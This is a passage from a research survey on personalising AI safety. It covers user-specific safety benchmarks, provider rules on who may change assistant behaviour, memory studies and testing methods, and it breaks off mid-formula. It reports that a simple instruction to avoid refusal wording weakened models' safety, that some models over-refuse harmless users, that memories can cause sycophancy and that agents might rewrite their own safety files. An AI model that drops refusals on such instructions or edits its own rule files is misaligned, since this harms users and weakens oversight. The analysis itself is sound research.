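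Suppose $c$ is 1, the search has made 16 trials, and the language model gives emotion and history of self-harm an importance of 0.3 each. Emotion has averaged 3.6 over eight trials, so its value is 3.6 + 0.3 × 4/9, or about 3.73. History of self-harm has averaged only 3.4, but over a single trial, so its value is 3.4 + 0.3 × 4/2 = 4.0. The search tries history of self-harm next because a single trial is weak evidence.

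When a user submits a real question, RAISE finds similar stored questions and uses their best sequences as a guide. After each reply from the user, the model checks whether it has enough information to answer safely. If it doesn't, the user gets another question.

Averaged over the six models, RAISE raised the safety score from 2.86 to 3.77, which Wu and colleagues report as a 31.6% increase. It asked an average of 2.7 questions per user. The increase was about three quarters of the gain from a full profile. Most of it came from letting the model keep asking questions until it had enough information, which raised the score to 3.56 even without the planned sequences. The gain ranged from 0.43 points for a small DeepSeek model to 1.42 for QwQ-32B.

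RAISE treats all questions as equally burdensome, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Most people would mind a question about self-harm far more than one about their age, and the sensitive attributes are often the informative ones. Real users may also lie or refuse to answer.

### Refusing one user and helping another

U-SafeBench, a stricter test by In and colleagues, measures whether a model refuses instructions that are dangerous only for certain people. It has 157 profiles, each a medical condition or a criminal record, and 1,507 instructions that would be harmless from most users. For example, a pregnant user asks an agent to buy beer, someone with an eating disorder asks how long a person can go without food, and someone with a record of arson asks for the best way to start a fire quickly. Another 429 cases pair such instructions with a harmless profile, such as a healthy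 man with no criminal record.

A model's safety score is the share of dangerous cases in which it refuses, and its helpfulness score is the share of harmless cases in which it complies. The table shows refusal rates for both conditions, so the rate for harmless cases is 100% minus the helpfulness score.

| Model | Refusals when the profile makes the request dangerous | Refusals when the profile is harmless |
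|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.8% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.4% | 8.2% |
| Average of 18 models | 18.6% | 18.4% |

In and colleagues concluded from the average of 18.6% that current models fail at user-specific safety. The failure looks worse because the average model refused about as often when the profile was harmless. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety score is close to GPT-4o's but seems to come mostly from refusing everybody. The comparison with harmless profiles is only rough, though, because some models refused more often with them, which suggests that the smaller set contains a different mix of instructions.

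Models did especially badly as agents. They refused 43.1% of dangerous questions but only 9.9% of dangerous tasks, such as buying a product that the user's illness rules out. Three versions of Llama Guard, which applies one standard to everyone, caught 4% to 6% of the dangerous cases. The version that In and colleagues published in November 2025 covers 20 models and reaches the same conclusion.

In one simple remedy, the model first wrote guidelines on what to avoid with this particular user, then answered with the guidelines in its input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safety score rose from 63.8% to 83.5%, and it also refused fewer harmless requests. But the average over 15 models rose only from 21.3% to 28.0%, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's score fell. Users could also easily weaken the models' safety by adding an instruction not to use the wording of a refusal, which cut the original average of 21.3% to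 8.9%.

The test measures safety narrowly, because it gives credit only for refusing. In another of its cases, a depressed adult wants the ingredients for a margarita. The adult is entitled to buy them, and a few careful words might do more good than a refusal. The guard in *PSG-Agent* has more options. It estimates the risk from 0 to 100, then allows the request, allows it under extra checks, refuses but offers an alternative, or refuses outright.

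Refusing a user because of a criminal record is harder to defend. Someone who committed arson twenty years ago may be going camping, and refusing to explain how to build a campfire treats that person as a suspect for life. The test also depends on the assistant knowing the user's profile, but few people would mention an arson conviction before asking for advice on fires.

### Why personal information helps in one test and harms in another

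Personal information raised safety scores in PENGUIN, but memories of ordinary conversations raised the rate of harmful answers in PS-Bench. GPT-4o showed both effects.

The results are compatible because the tests measure different things. PENGUIN asks ordinary questions on behalf of people who may be at risk, so a good answer depends on their circumstances. The requests in PS-Bench are ones an assistant should refuse, and the user's hobbies and routines are at best irrelevant to them. An assistant that fits its answers to the user could therefore give better advice on PENGUIN and more harmful answers on PS-Bench. Ruth's assistant can write her a safer meal plan if it has a record of her past eating disorder, but a note about her Sunday cooking may make the poisoning question look innocent.

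The kind of information differs too, because PENGUIN's profiles explicitly list risk factors, while a memory system retrieves whatever resembles the request. A developer therefore can't use PENGUIN to show that memory doesn't weaken refusals, and PS-Bench isn't evidence that an assistant should forget a user's illness.

### Tightening, loosening and applying one rule to different facts

People who disagree about uniform rules often have different kinds of variation in mind. Let $A(x)$ again be the set of answers to request $x$ that the common rules allow. Tightening the rules gives a vulnerable user a smaller set than $A(x)$, for example by removing severe diets from the answers Ruth can receive. Age-based product settings do this for young users. Loosening the rules gives an authorised user a larger set than $A(x)$, as when a hospital pharmacist can get details of lethal doses that the assistant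 withholds from the public.

A developer can also keep one rule for everybody but let its result depend on the situation, $s$, so that the permitted set is $A(x, s)$. Because $A$ is the same for all users, two people in the same situation get the same treatment, but one person may get different answers when their situation changes.

Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, work through such a rule for a care robot whose user asks it to open the curtains. They write the rule as a sequence of checks. The robot first checks whether the user has enough clothes on, and opens the curtains if she does. If she doesn't, it checks her distress and opens them only if that is high.

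"Dressed" and "distressed" are matters of degree, so the robot needs numbers for them. In the paper's example, a user gives a value to each kind of clothing: 1 for a dress, 0.8 for nightwear, 0.5 for trousers or a skirt, 0.4 for a shirt, 0.1 for things like socks and 0 for jewellery. She also sets a threshold of 0.8 for being dressed. The robot adds up the values of what she is wearing, counting each kind once. She counts as dressed in a shirt and trousers, which total 0.9, but the curtains stay closed if she is wearing only a shirt, which scores 0.4.

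The robot detects distress from her heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, judged against what is normal for her age. These readings also produce degrees between 0 and 1, but the final action is all or nothing. The exception for distress overrides the usual rule, so the robot never opens the curtains halfway as a compromise between the two.

Another user might assign nightwear a value of only 0.3. The robot would then keep her curtains closed when she wears clothes that count as dressed for the first user, even though both users have the same rule and exception. This is harmless because the rule protects each user's own modesty. She could even abolish the rule for herself by setting the threshold to zero, without harming anyone else. But letting users choose the threshold could harm others if the rule protects other people, as with the gas concentration at which an alarm sounds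 in a shared building.

Much of what In and colleagues call a user-specific standard could be written as common rules with conditions. A rule against giving overdose thresholds to anyone who seems suicidal applies to every user, though most will never notice it. The developer can publish and test the rule's conditions, which addresses much of the concern about equal treatment and predictability. This works only with a modest number of exceptions, because a rule with a separate clause for each of 157 profiles would be uniform in name only. The assistant must still judge whether a user is suicidal, and it will sometimes be wrong.

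A provider should demand much stronger evidence about a user before loosening a safety rule than before tightening one. If an assistant becomes stricter because of a false belief about a user, that user loses some help. This loss isn't trivial. Yildirim's agents, for example, did less of their ordinary work for users who mentioned a mental health condition. But if an assistant relaxes a rule because of a false belief, other people may be injured.

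### Loosening rules for authorised users

Zhang and colleagues designed a method that lets a provider adjust a model's rules for one customer without retraining the model. The customer writes a safety config, a plain-language description of what the model may and may not produce, and the provider adds it to the system prompt. A games company's config permits graphic fights with blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs. A config can also tighten the rules. One for a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions excludes alcoholic drinks, and when a user asked for a story about somebody who opens a bar, the model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea.

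To deal with unverifiable claims, the method lets only authorised people, such as safety experts at the games company, submit a config. The provider reviews it, changes it where necessary and gives the company access to a model that already contains the approved version. An employee who tells the model that severed limbs are fine has no authority to change the config.

Models follow such detailed instructions poorly without special training, so Zhang and colleagues trained them on up to 122,000 pairs of better and worse answers. To rank the answers, a program penalized each one slightly for every kind of risky content it contained that the config allowed, more for failing to address the request, and most for every kind of content that the config forbade. This scoring was meant to teach the model to use permitted content when a request needed it, and to refuse when answering would break the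 config.

The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with separate figures for configs that allowed kinds of content held out from training. The number before the slash is the percentage of answers that were helpful and followed the config, and the number after it is the percentage that were helpful but broke the config.

| Method | Familiar configs | New configs |
|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt, no special training | 23.7 / 2.0 | 14.7 / 2.9 |
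| With special training | 52.0 / 5.2 | 42.8 / 8.0 |
| With special training and a self-check | 45.5 / 3.0 | 36.6 / 4.0 |

Training more than doubled both the useful answers and the forbidden ones. In the self-check, the same model judged its answers against the config and replaced those that failed with refusals. This halved the forbidden answers for new configs but also removed some useful ones. On ordinary safety tests, the model's average score was 98.7% both before and after training, so learning to follow configs did not noticeably weaken its default behaviour.

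Zhang and colleagues summarise performance in a single score that hides part of this drawback. They rate each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and make the rating negative if the answer breaks the config, so a refusal counts as 0. In a smaller test with human judges, the trained model scored 0.597, although 8% of its answers were helpful but broke the config. Another model scored 0.580 after the researchers replaced every forbidden answer with a refusal. The score is a weighted sum, so enough good answers can make up for a few forbidden ones. That may be acceptable for a games company's house style, but a common safety rule needs a separate count of violations.

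*PALETTE* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reserves looser safety rules for professionals whose credentials the provider has checked, such as a vaccine researcher who asks about the Nipah virus. Checking a credential still doesn't show what the person will do with the answer. A universal ethical floor, like the one in Watson and colleagues' system, could keep a few requests blocked under every configuration.

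### Who should set the bounds?

Kirk and colleagues argue that a model that treats every user the same is less neutral than it seems. Developers train a model's behaviour partly on ratings by hired workers, often fewer than a hundred and mostly in the United States. In one project the five busiest workers supplied half the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. The resulting model is already personalised to the raters and to the company that wrote their instructions. Kirk and colleagues call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker" and doubt that any single model could suit everyone.

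One proposal is to let people openly adapt a model, which might learn three things: their preferences (such as a liking for short replies), knowledge about them, and their values and ideology. Each benefit comes with a related risk. A more useful assistant can be more addictive, and a more sympathetic one can lead people to reveal too much or grow too attached. Learning a user's values gives minorities a model that isn't built around somebody else's outlook, but it may also confirm people's prejudices and, over millions of users, divide a society further.

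The three-tier policy described at the beginning lets users adapt the model, but the limits set by the state and the provider override users' wishes. The policy establishes which tier prevails in a conflict, but leaves open the harder question of who should write the upper tiers.

Providers are an awkward choice to set the limits, because Kirk and colleagues criticise technology companies for prescribing answers to questions of value. Their middle tier largely leaves companies with that power, as does the method of Zhang and colleagues, in which the provider reviews and may rewrite every config. A company has commercial reasons to be too strict about subjects that attract bad publicity and too lenient with large customers. Publishing the limits and the reasons for each refusal would help outsiders notice this, but would not give them a say in the limits.

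States have a better claim to set limits, at least where citizens can vote out the people who set them. But laws differ, so a rule that a provider applies to all its users in one country may not exist in another. A state can also use the top tier for purposes largely unrelated to safety. A publisher can exclude alcohol from its own stories, and readers can still buy other books. If a government put the same exclusion in the top tier, it would apply to every assistant in the country, and neither the provider nor the user could lift it.

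## What can users change in the assistants now in use, and what stays fixed?

Users of the main commercial assistants can change how an assistant writes, what it remembers about them and which of their accounts it can read. They can't switch off the provider's hard safety rules, and some legal duties apply whatever settings they choose. Users can change many defaults, such as advice to see a doctor, in some situations but not in others. Providers describe these arrangements in some detail, but outsiders have checked few of them.

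### Who may change which behaviour

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company reorganised the document around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes three levels of authority. OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Developers, who build products on the models, direct their own applications within those boundaries. Users direct the model's work within the limits OpenAI and the developer set.

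In its earlier account of the Spec, OpenAI said the model should apply a hard safety boundary when a user asks for help making a bomb, but should generally provide a comic insult on request because the policy against abuse is only a default. OpenAI keeps the list of hard rules fairly short so that users and developers have as much freedom as safety allows. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) described the assistant as a tool and said it wanted to maximise people's ability to customise it.

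The October 2026 revision gives users more control over style. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because the right form for an answer depends on the user's language, culture and tastes. The company treats feedback and context as evidence of those tastes.

Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't adopt one merely because it infers from context that the user would like it. Ruth, for example, could ask for a campaigner's case for vegetarianism. Her assistant should not slant an ordinary answer about nutrition because its memory includes the fact that she doesn't eat meat. This rule prohibits the sycophancy that Jain and colleagues found when they gave models a memory profile.

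The revision also added a section on context, memory and personalisation. In one of its examples, the model helps someone compare job offers and remembers that the person values predictable hours. It may use this preference if it shows the person the assumption and lets them correct it.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude has a similar structure. It distinguishes three "principals" whose instructions Claude should take into account: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users. An operator is what OpenAI calls a developer. Operators can give Claude another name and personality, confine it to certain tasks or restrict what users may change. They can also let users change more than usual, but can't give users more authority than operators have.

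Anthropic gives operators more trust than users because operators have agreed to its usage policies and accepted responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. Claude should follow an unusual restriction from an operator if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it. Users can still adjust some defaults. For example, they can ask for crude language or harsh feedback. If there are no signs of risk, they can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal problems.

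Some of Anthropic's fixed rules protect users from operators. An operator can't instruct Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or to withhold basic safety information when a life is in danger. The hard constraints described earlier apply to everyone. Anthropic made them absolute because it judges the stakes so high, or legitimate exceptions so rare, that a fixed response is worth the occasional mistake.

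| Who can change it | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Style, an explicitly requested perspective, permission for a comic insult | Crude language, harsh feedback, suggestions of professional help when there are no signs of risk |
| The developer or operator | How an application works within OpenAI's boundaries | Claude's persona and tasks, and how much users may change |
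| Neither | Hard rules, such as the one against helping to make a bomb | Hard constraints, such as the one against helping with a bioweapons attack, and basic protections for users |

Providers can still change the rules themselves. Anthropic's 2023 constitution was a list of principles drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service (Fortune, 2026). In January 2026, Anthropic replaced it with the current version, which gives reasons as well as rules. The company may also issue more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Anthropic said when it announced the new constitution that Claude should give these guidelines priority over general helpfulness, but that they should never conflict with the constitution. A user therefore can't always tell from the constitution alone how Claude should handle a medical question.

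In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with revealing things a company might prefer not to discuss, such as that its own interests generally take precedence over those of users and operators. But he argues that the transparency could have been more meaningful. Publishing the order of priority lets users see where they rank but doesn't let them change it.

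Other companies publish less about who may change what. Google's policy guidelines for the Gemini app list kinds of output the app should avoid, such as instructions for suicide and sexually explicit material, but don't set out levels of authority in comparable detail. xAI has published system prompts for its assistant, Grok, since May 2025, though these don't show the behaviour that training instilled.

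### Asking for answers without safety caveats

Suppose Ruth writes "no safety caveats" in her assistant's settings. This could be a request about style, a request to leave out information she needs, or an attempt to get help that the assistant should refuse. The assistant can't tell which from the wording alone, so it has to interpret the setting for each question.

Ruth first asks how to cook dried red kidney beans in a slow cooker. The beans contain a toxin that slow cooking may not destroy, so they need boiling first. Both documents allow the assistant to replace a paragraph of warnings with a recipe step, "boil the beans hard before you put them in." OpenAI's revised Spec requires the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and leaving out that step could make Ruth and her housemates ill.

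Ruth then asks how long she can safely go without food. If Claude knows nothing about her health, a short factual answer may be enough. If it remembers her past eating disorder, Anthropic's condition about signs of risk applies, and Claude should not simply drop its concern. Anthropic also wants Claude to examine requests to remove a protection more closely than requests to be careful. If Ruth had asked for extra warnings instead, Claude would have had little reason to hesitate.

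The answer is harder to predict from OpenAI's document. Harm minimisation supports adding a warning, while respect for human agency supports giving an adult the plain answer she asked for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He criticises it for using many examples with obvious answers, which don't teach the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases. A model would need better examples for questions like the one about fasting.

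If Ruth finally asks how to make her housemate ill without his noticing, her setting can shorten the refusal but can't remove it.

The business running the app can change the result for the first two questions. If Ruth uses Claude through a slimming clinic's app and the clinic requires a warning about fasting, her setting can't remove that warning. Even if the clinic forbids all warnings, Claude should still give basic safety information when her life is at risk.

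These are the providers' intentions, but a request about wording may be less harmless in practice than the providers suggest. When In and colleagues tested older models, an instruction not to use the wording of a refusal was enough to weaken the models' safety. OpenAI still says that its models don't fully reflect the Spec, as CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported after the October revision. Anthropic promises to be open about where Claude departs from the constitution, for instance in its system cards.

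### What ChatGPT lets users see and change

Users can tell ChatGPT about themselves through custom instructions and memory. Users write the custom instructions, so they can read and edit all of them. Memory is harder to inspect because ChatGPT compiles it from several sources. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, these can include past chats, saved memories, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can also choose a ready-made personality, such as friendly or efficient, which changes the style of ChatGPT's answers.

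The table lists the main controls over memory. Which of them a user has depends on the plan, region and version of the product.

| Control | What the user can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Read an overview, correct it or ask ChatGPT not to mention something again | The original chats and files, and any remembered details that the summary omits |
| Saved memories | Read and delete individual entries | Mentions in past chats; OpenAI may keep logs of deleted entries for up to 30 days |
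| Sources below an answer | Open the chats, files or emails that contributed to it, and mark them as relevant or not | Influences that the list doesn't show |
| Memory switched off | Stop memory from personalising answers | Past chats, which ChatGPT may use if the user switches memory on again |
| Unpersonalised temporary chat | Start a conversation without memories or custom instructions | Limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations |

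To remove her eating disorder from ChatGPT's memory completely, Ruth therefore has to delete the saved memory, the chat where she mentioned it and any file or email that mentions it.

Users also can't turn off one use of context. OpenAI keeps "limited safety and security uses" separate from personalisation, so they continue in rare, high-risk situations even when memory is off. The help page doesn't define these situations. The exception makes sense if someone has recently described a plan to hurt another person, because otherwise they could escape a safety rule by changing a setting. It also means that earlier conversations may still have an effect after a user switches memory off.

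Companies and institutions can restrict their members' choices further. In ChatGPT for Healthcare, for example, the newer memory system is off by default, and an administrator decides who may use it.

### Claude, Gemini and Copilot

Claude users can write preferences, set up projects with their own instructions and files, and use a memory that Claude compiles from past chats. Anthropic introduced this memory for business customers in September 2025 and for paying individuals the following month. Users can read and edit a summary of the memory, and incognito chats add nothing to it. Each project has a separate memory, so notes from a user's job needn't affect their conversations about cooking.

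Gemini can also use past chats and written instructions. In January 2026 Google announced Personal Intelligence, an optional feature that lets Gemini draw on services such as Gmail, Google Photos and YouTube. Users choose which services to connect, but they can't tell from looking at their own emails and photos which facts Gemini will infer. Zaman and Hoque (2026) argue in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* that such connections shift the privacy risk from chat memory to the movement of data between apps. For instance, an assistant might link a question about an illness to a hospital appointment in the user's calendar.

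Microsoft's Copilot remembers details from conversations and lets users view and delete those details. In October 2025 Microsoft added connections to services such as Outlook and Google Drive, along with a conversation style called Real Talk, meant to challenge the user's assumptions. Users who worry about flattery could choose that style, but those most affected by flattery may be the least likely to choose it.

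These controls let users inspect much of what an assistant has stored about them. They show less about how the assistant selects memories for a particular answer, and almost nothing about how a memory affects its judgement. Ruth may see that a note about Sunday dinners contributed to an answer but be unable to tell whether the note led the assistant to mistake a dangerous question for an innocent one.

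### Settings for children and teenagers

Age-based protections differ from other personal settings because the user may not be allowed to remove them. OpenAI said in its Under-18 Principles of December 2025 that its models should put a teenager's safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and encourage support from people offline. The general principles of the Model Spec still apply to teenagers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a further update on 18 August that clarified which kinds of relational interaction with teenagers are appropriate.

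OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory and voice. The teenager's account also gets stronger protection against graphic content, romantic role-play and other unsuitable material. The parent can remove this protection but the teenager can't, so it isn't quite a user preference or a rule for all users.

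These settings depend on knowing the user's age. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating it from behaviour and account information, and adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can prove their age. Anthropic instead requires users of its Claude app to be at least 18. It therefore doesn't need a full set of teenage settings, but Claude still has to respond sensibly when a user is obviously under 18.

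### What ChatGPT remembered in practice

OpenAI has described memory as a feature under the user's control. Dash, Wu and colleagues tested this description against real conversations in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (ACM Web Conference 2026). Eighty people, mostly from Europe and the United States, used their right under European data-protection law to obtain their ChatGPT records and then donated them. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations.

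ChatGPT stored memories with an internal tool called "bio", which left a record of each change. The researchers used these records to find 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the participants. They matched each memory with the message that prompted it and searched that message for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "add to memory".

Only 84 of the 2,050 memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request. ChatGPT created the rest on its own. The search may have missed some requests, because people can ask indirectly and the trigger words the researchers list are all English. But Zaman and Hoque found a similar share, 4.64%, among 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowed for spelling mistakes.

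OpenAI's documentation also said that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so the 96% figure does not mean that OpenAI broke its own rules. The finding does show that users seldom used the control that OpenAI emphasised, and that for most memories they had control only after ChatGPT had stored something.

Dash and colleagues also used GPT-4o to classify what the memories contained. They found psychological content in 52% of the memories, but the category was very broad, covering emotions, beliefs, intentions and desires, including ordinary preferences and goals as desires. Desires appeared in 73% of the psychological memories and emotions in 14%. Under this definition, Ruth's liking for short replies could count as psychological. Some entries were much more intimate, such as one recording a fear of failure in major career decisions.

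The study's findings on sensitive data are more troubling. OpenAI says in a help page about its annual review feature that ChatGPT is trained not to remember details such as health information proactively unless the user explicitly asks. Yet 7% of the memories in the study, about 144, contained what European law treats as special categories of personal data, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Participants had requested only 84 memories of any kind, so ChatGPT stored at least about 60 of the sensitive ones without a request. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the participants.

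These figures depend on GPT-4o's judgement. On a sample of 100 memories, GPT-4o agreed with human annotators 93% of the time about psychological content but only 74% of the time about personal data. The exact share of sensitive memories is therefore uncertain, though it would be zero only if GPT-4o had wrongly labelled a great many memories as sensitive.

Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the memories in their study disclosed something about health, but that figure probably exaggerates the problem. They counted age, gender and occupation as health disclosures when these gave context to a health question, and such details made up 62% of the disclosures. Their classifier also gave 82% of all memories the lowest score for privacy risk, so many of the health disclosures must have received that score. It rated 3.63% of memories as high or extreme risk, almost exactly the share for the original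 conversations (3.62%), which doesn't support their broader claim that memory selectively concentrates dangerous information. Memory may still increase the harm by keeping a temporary problem on record as though it were permanent.

Most memories were reasonably accurate. In the study by Dash and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 77% of them as directly stated or closely implied by the user, and another 14% as following logically from the conversation. It rated 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. One participant had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. A few low ratings were probably unfair because the memory came from an uploaded file that GPT-4o didn't have access to. A wrong memory about a user's medical qualification could do more damage than one about music, because it might lead an assistant to relax its caution.

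A rule against remembering health information can also harm users. If OpenAI kept its promise perfectly, ChatGPT would not remember Ruth's eating disorder unless she asked it to, and might give her the dangerous meal plan described earlier. Dash and colleagues developed a tool that rewrites messages to remove personal details, for example by turning a statement about needing to quit cannabis into a general question about how people quit. They report that more than 94% of the rewritten messages prevented sensitive information from being attributed to the user. But an assistant that saw only the rewritten message would have less reason to notice that the user needed help.

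### The memory system has changed since

Both studies examined ChatGPT's list of saved memories, which OpenAI no longer uses as its main memory system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the change. OpenAI introduced saved memories in April 2024 and a year later added "dreaming", a process that reviews past chats in the background. In June 2026 it began to introduce a stronger version that continually updates a picture of the user and can work without the old list.

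ChatGPT's new memory system corrects some faults of the old one. For example, if a user says that she is going to Singapore in July, the system can later revise its record to say that she went. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reports that users can read the summary of these memories at any time, add to it and tell ChatGPT when to use what it has stored.

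But a summary is harder to check than a list. Zaman and Hoque note that individual entries are no longer visible by default, although users can return to the older system where OpenAI still offers it. In the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, one user objected that the old list had served as "a lightweight configuration layer". That user had written each memory deliberately, like a setting in a program. When a system rewrites its own summary, users can't be as sure that an instruction will keep its wording.

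The change also makes the system harder for outsiders to study. To Zaman and Hoque's knowledge, ChatGPT's data exports no longer include the memory entries, and they found no comparable memory field in exports from Claude or Gemini. The finding that ChatGPT created 96% of memories without a request therefore reliably describes only the old system. With dreaming, the share may matter less, because the system is designed to learn without requests.

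OpenAI evaluates the new memory on whether it carries useful facts forward, follows preferences and stays up to date. These criteria don't cover whether the assistant still refuses the harmful requests it refused without memory, so it could improve on all three and still become more susceptible to intent legitimation.

### OpenClaw and users who run their own agent

In ChatGPT, the provider writes the system prompt and the user adjusts what the provider allows. OpenClaw is an open-source personal agent that people run on their own computers and reach through messaging apps. Its users can write the system prompt as well as adjust the settings. Luo and colleagues chose it as their case study of personal agents in real use.

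OpenClaw keeps its instructions, the agent's personality and its memories in text files. Ruth could open the personality file and delete a sentence telling the agent to ask before sending emails. She could also read every stored memory in full, which makes OpenClaw much easier to inspect than a commercial assistant that shows only a partial summary of its memories. Because she can edit the files herself, there is no distinction between a user's setting and an operator's rule. Anthropic decides whether someone is an operator or a user by their role in the conversation, so a person who writes the system prompt for their own agent has an operator's authority.

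The underlying model still has whatever safety behaviour its developers trained into it. If Ruth's agent sends its requests to Claude, her files can't remove Anthropic's hard constraints or the checks it runs on its servers. If she instead runs an open model on her own computer, no provider checks her requests, and she could choose a version that somebody has retrained to stop refusing them.

The agent may also be able to edit the files. A rule such as "ask before deleting anything" then works only if the agent doesn't rewrite it. The iDorm's frost rule would have the same weakness if learning could change the safety rule base. Ruth could make the file read-only, or put the rule in a separate program that checks each command. Either measure would protect her from the agent, but she could reverse it, so it wouldn't protect anyone else from her.

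### Duties that a user's settings can't remove

Providers can change their own rules, but the law can impose duties that neither they nor their users may waive. The clearest examples apply to companion chatbots, which are designed to keep people company or can sustain a relationship with them.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across several conversations. It excludes some products, such as customer-service bots. An assistant that remembers users and talks about their feelings fits the definition better than one that forgets every conversation, so adding memory could bring a product under the law.

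The operator of such a chatbot must tell users that it is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. The operator must also have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. This duty applies even if a user asks the companion chatbot never to mention helplines. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages per violation.

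For users the operator knows to be minors, SB 243 adds duties that include measures against sexually explicit material and a reminder, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that the user should take a break. The statute requires the reminder "by default", which may let someone turn it off. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires regular reminders for adults as well as children, and a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts.

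China's rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator published in December 2025 went further than California's law in several respects. It would have required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over if a user explicitly threatened suicide, and a guardian's consent for minors to use emotional companionship services. It would also have required providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence. Providers must learn about the individual user to do this, so a duty that is the same for everyone can force an assistant to adapt.

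The European Union has no equivalent statute for companion chatbots, but its AI Act sets limits on all assistants. Since February 2025 it has banned systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. If a system used someone's debts to push them into gambling, the provider couldn't excuse it by saying that the user had switched personalisation on. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious.

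European data-protection law gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues could study ChatGPT's memory because participants used that right. The right applies regardless of what a product's settings page shows, so a European user could probably demand remembered information that a summary or standard export leaves out.

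## How can one test that the common rules still hold for every user?

To check whether user adaptation has weakened the common rules, a tester has to compare the adapted assistant's answers with the stateless baseline's. The comparison is simple, but covering every user is much harder, because a serious failure that affects one person in a hundred barely changes the average.

### A paired test, step by step

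The tester first collects requests that the assistant should refuse from anyone, then adds harmless requests on similar subjects so that an assistant can't pass by refusing everything. For each user, the assistant responds to every request without any user data, with that user's data and with another user's data. The model, the system prompt and any instruction to personalise stay the same. The tester uses a copy of the assistant's memory of the user and discards it afterwards. Otherwise the real memory would contain hundreds of questions about poisons and weapons that the user never asked.

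Testing the assistant with another person's data shows whether an effect comes from Ruth's profile in particular or from having any profile. *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a stress-management chatbot, compared only versions with and without a memory of body data. *APeB* (2026), a test of how well models predict a user's choices, gave models in 500 sessions either no history, the user's own history or a stranger's history of the same length. The strangers' histories hardly changed the results, whereas the users' own histories improved them substantially, so the benefit came from information about the user and not from the extra text.

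A safety test could use the same comparison. The harmful-answer rates in this table are invented.

| No user data | Another user's data | Own data | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 8% | Something specific to this user's data weakens the rules |
| 2% | 8% | 8% | Personal data of any kind weakens them |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | Any effect is too small for the test to detect |

The tester should borrow data from several people, because one stranger's profile may happen to be risky too. A nearly empty profile is another useful control. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested two personas for models to adopt, and each sharply reduced refusals. The study couldn't show whether any persona would have had the same effect, and it suggested trying one without personality traits, such as a bare name.

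Comparing the answers request by request also helps. Suppose the assistant answers 10 of 500 requests harmfully both with and without Ruth's data. The rate is 2% each time, but if the ten requests are different, the assistant with her data answers ten requests harmfully that it otherwise refuses, and refuses the ten it otherwise answers harmfully. Some answers would change even without her data, because models choose their words partly at random. Running the stateless baseline twice shows how often this happens.

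The tester repeats all this after each change to the memory system, the adapter or the base model. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that even routine tidying of memories can change whom a piece of information is attributed to and how the system may use it. If a summary turns "Ruth's sister is a nurse" into "Ruth is a nurse", Ruth's assistant may become less careful when she asks about lethal doses.

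### What swapping profiles revealed in a Delft study

A bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology shows how much the comparison with strangers can change the interpretation of a result. Slanina (2026), in *Value-Aware Post-Decoding Reranking for Training-Free Personalisation of LLM Outputs*, adapted answers to each person's tolerance for six kinds of toxic language, such as insults, profanity and threats. The profiles came from people's ratings of answers in the PRISM collection. For user $u$ and kind of toxicity $c$, the profile value is

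$$w_{u,c} = \frac{\sum_p d_{u,p}\,T_c(p)}{\sum_p d_{u,p}},$$

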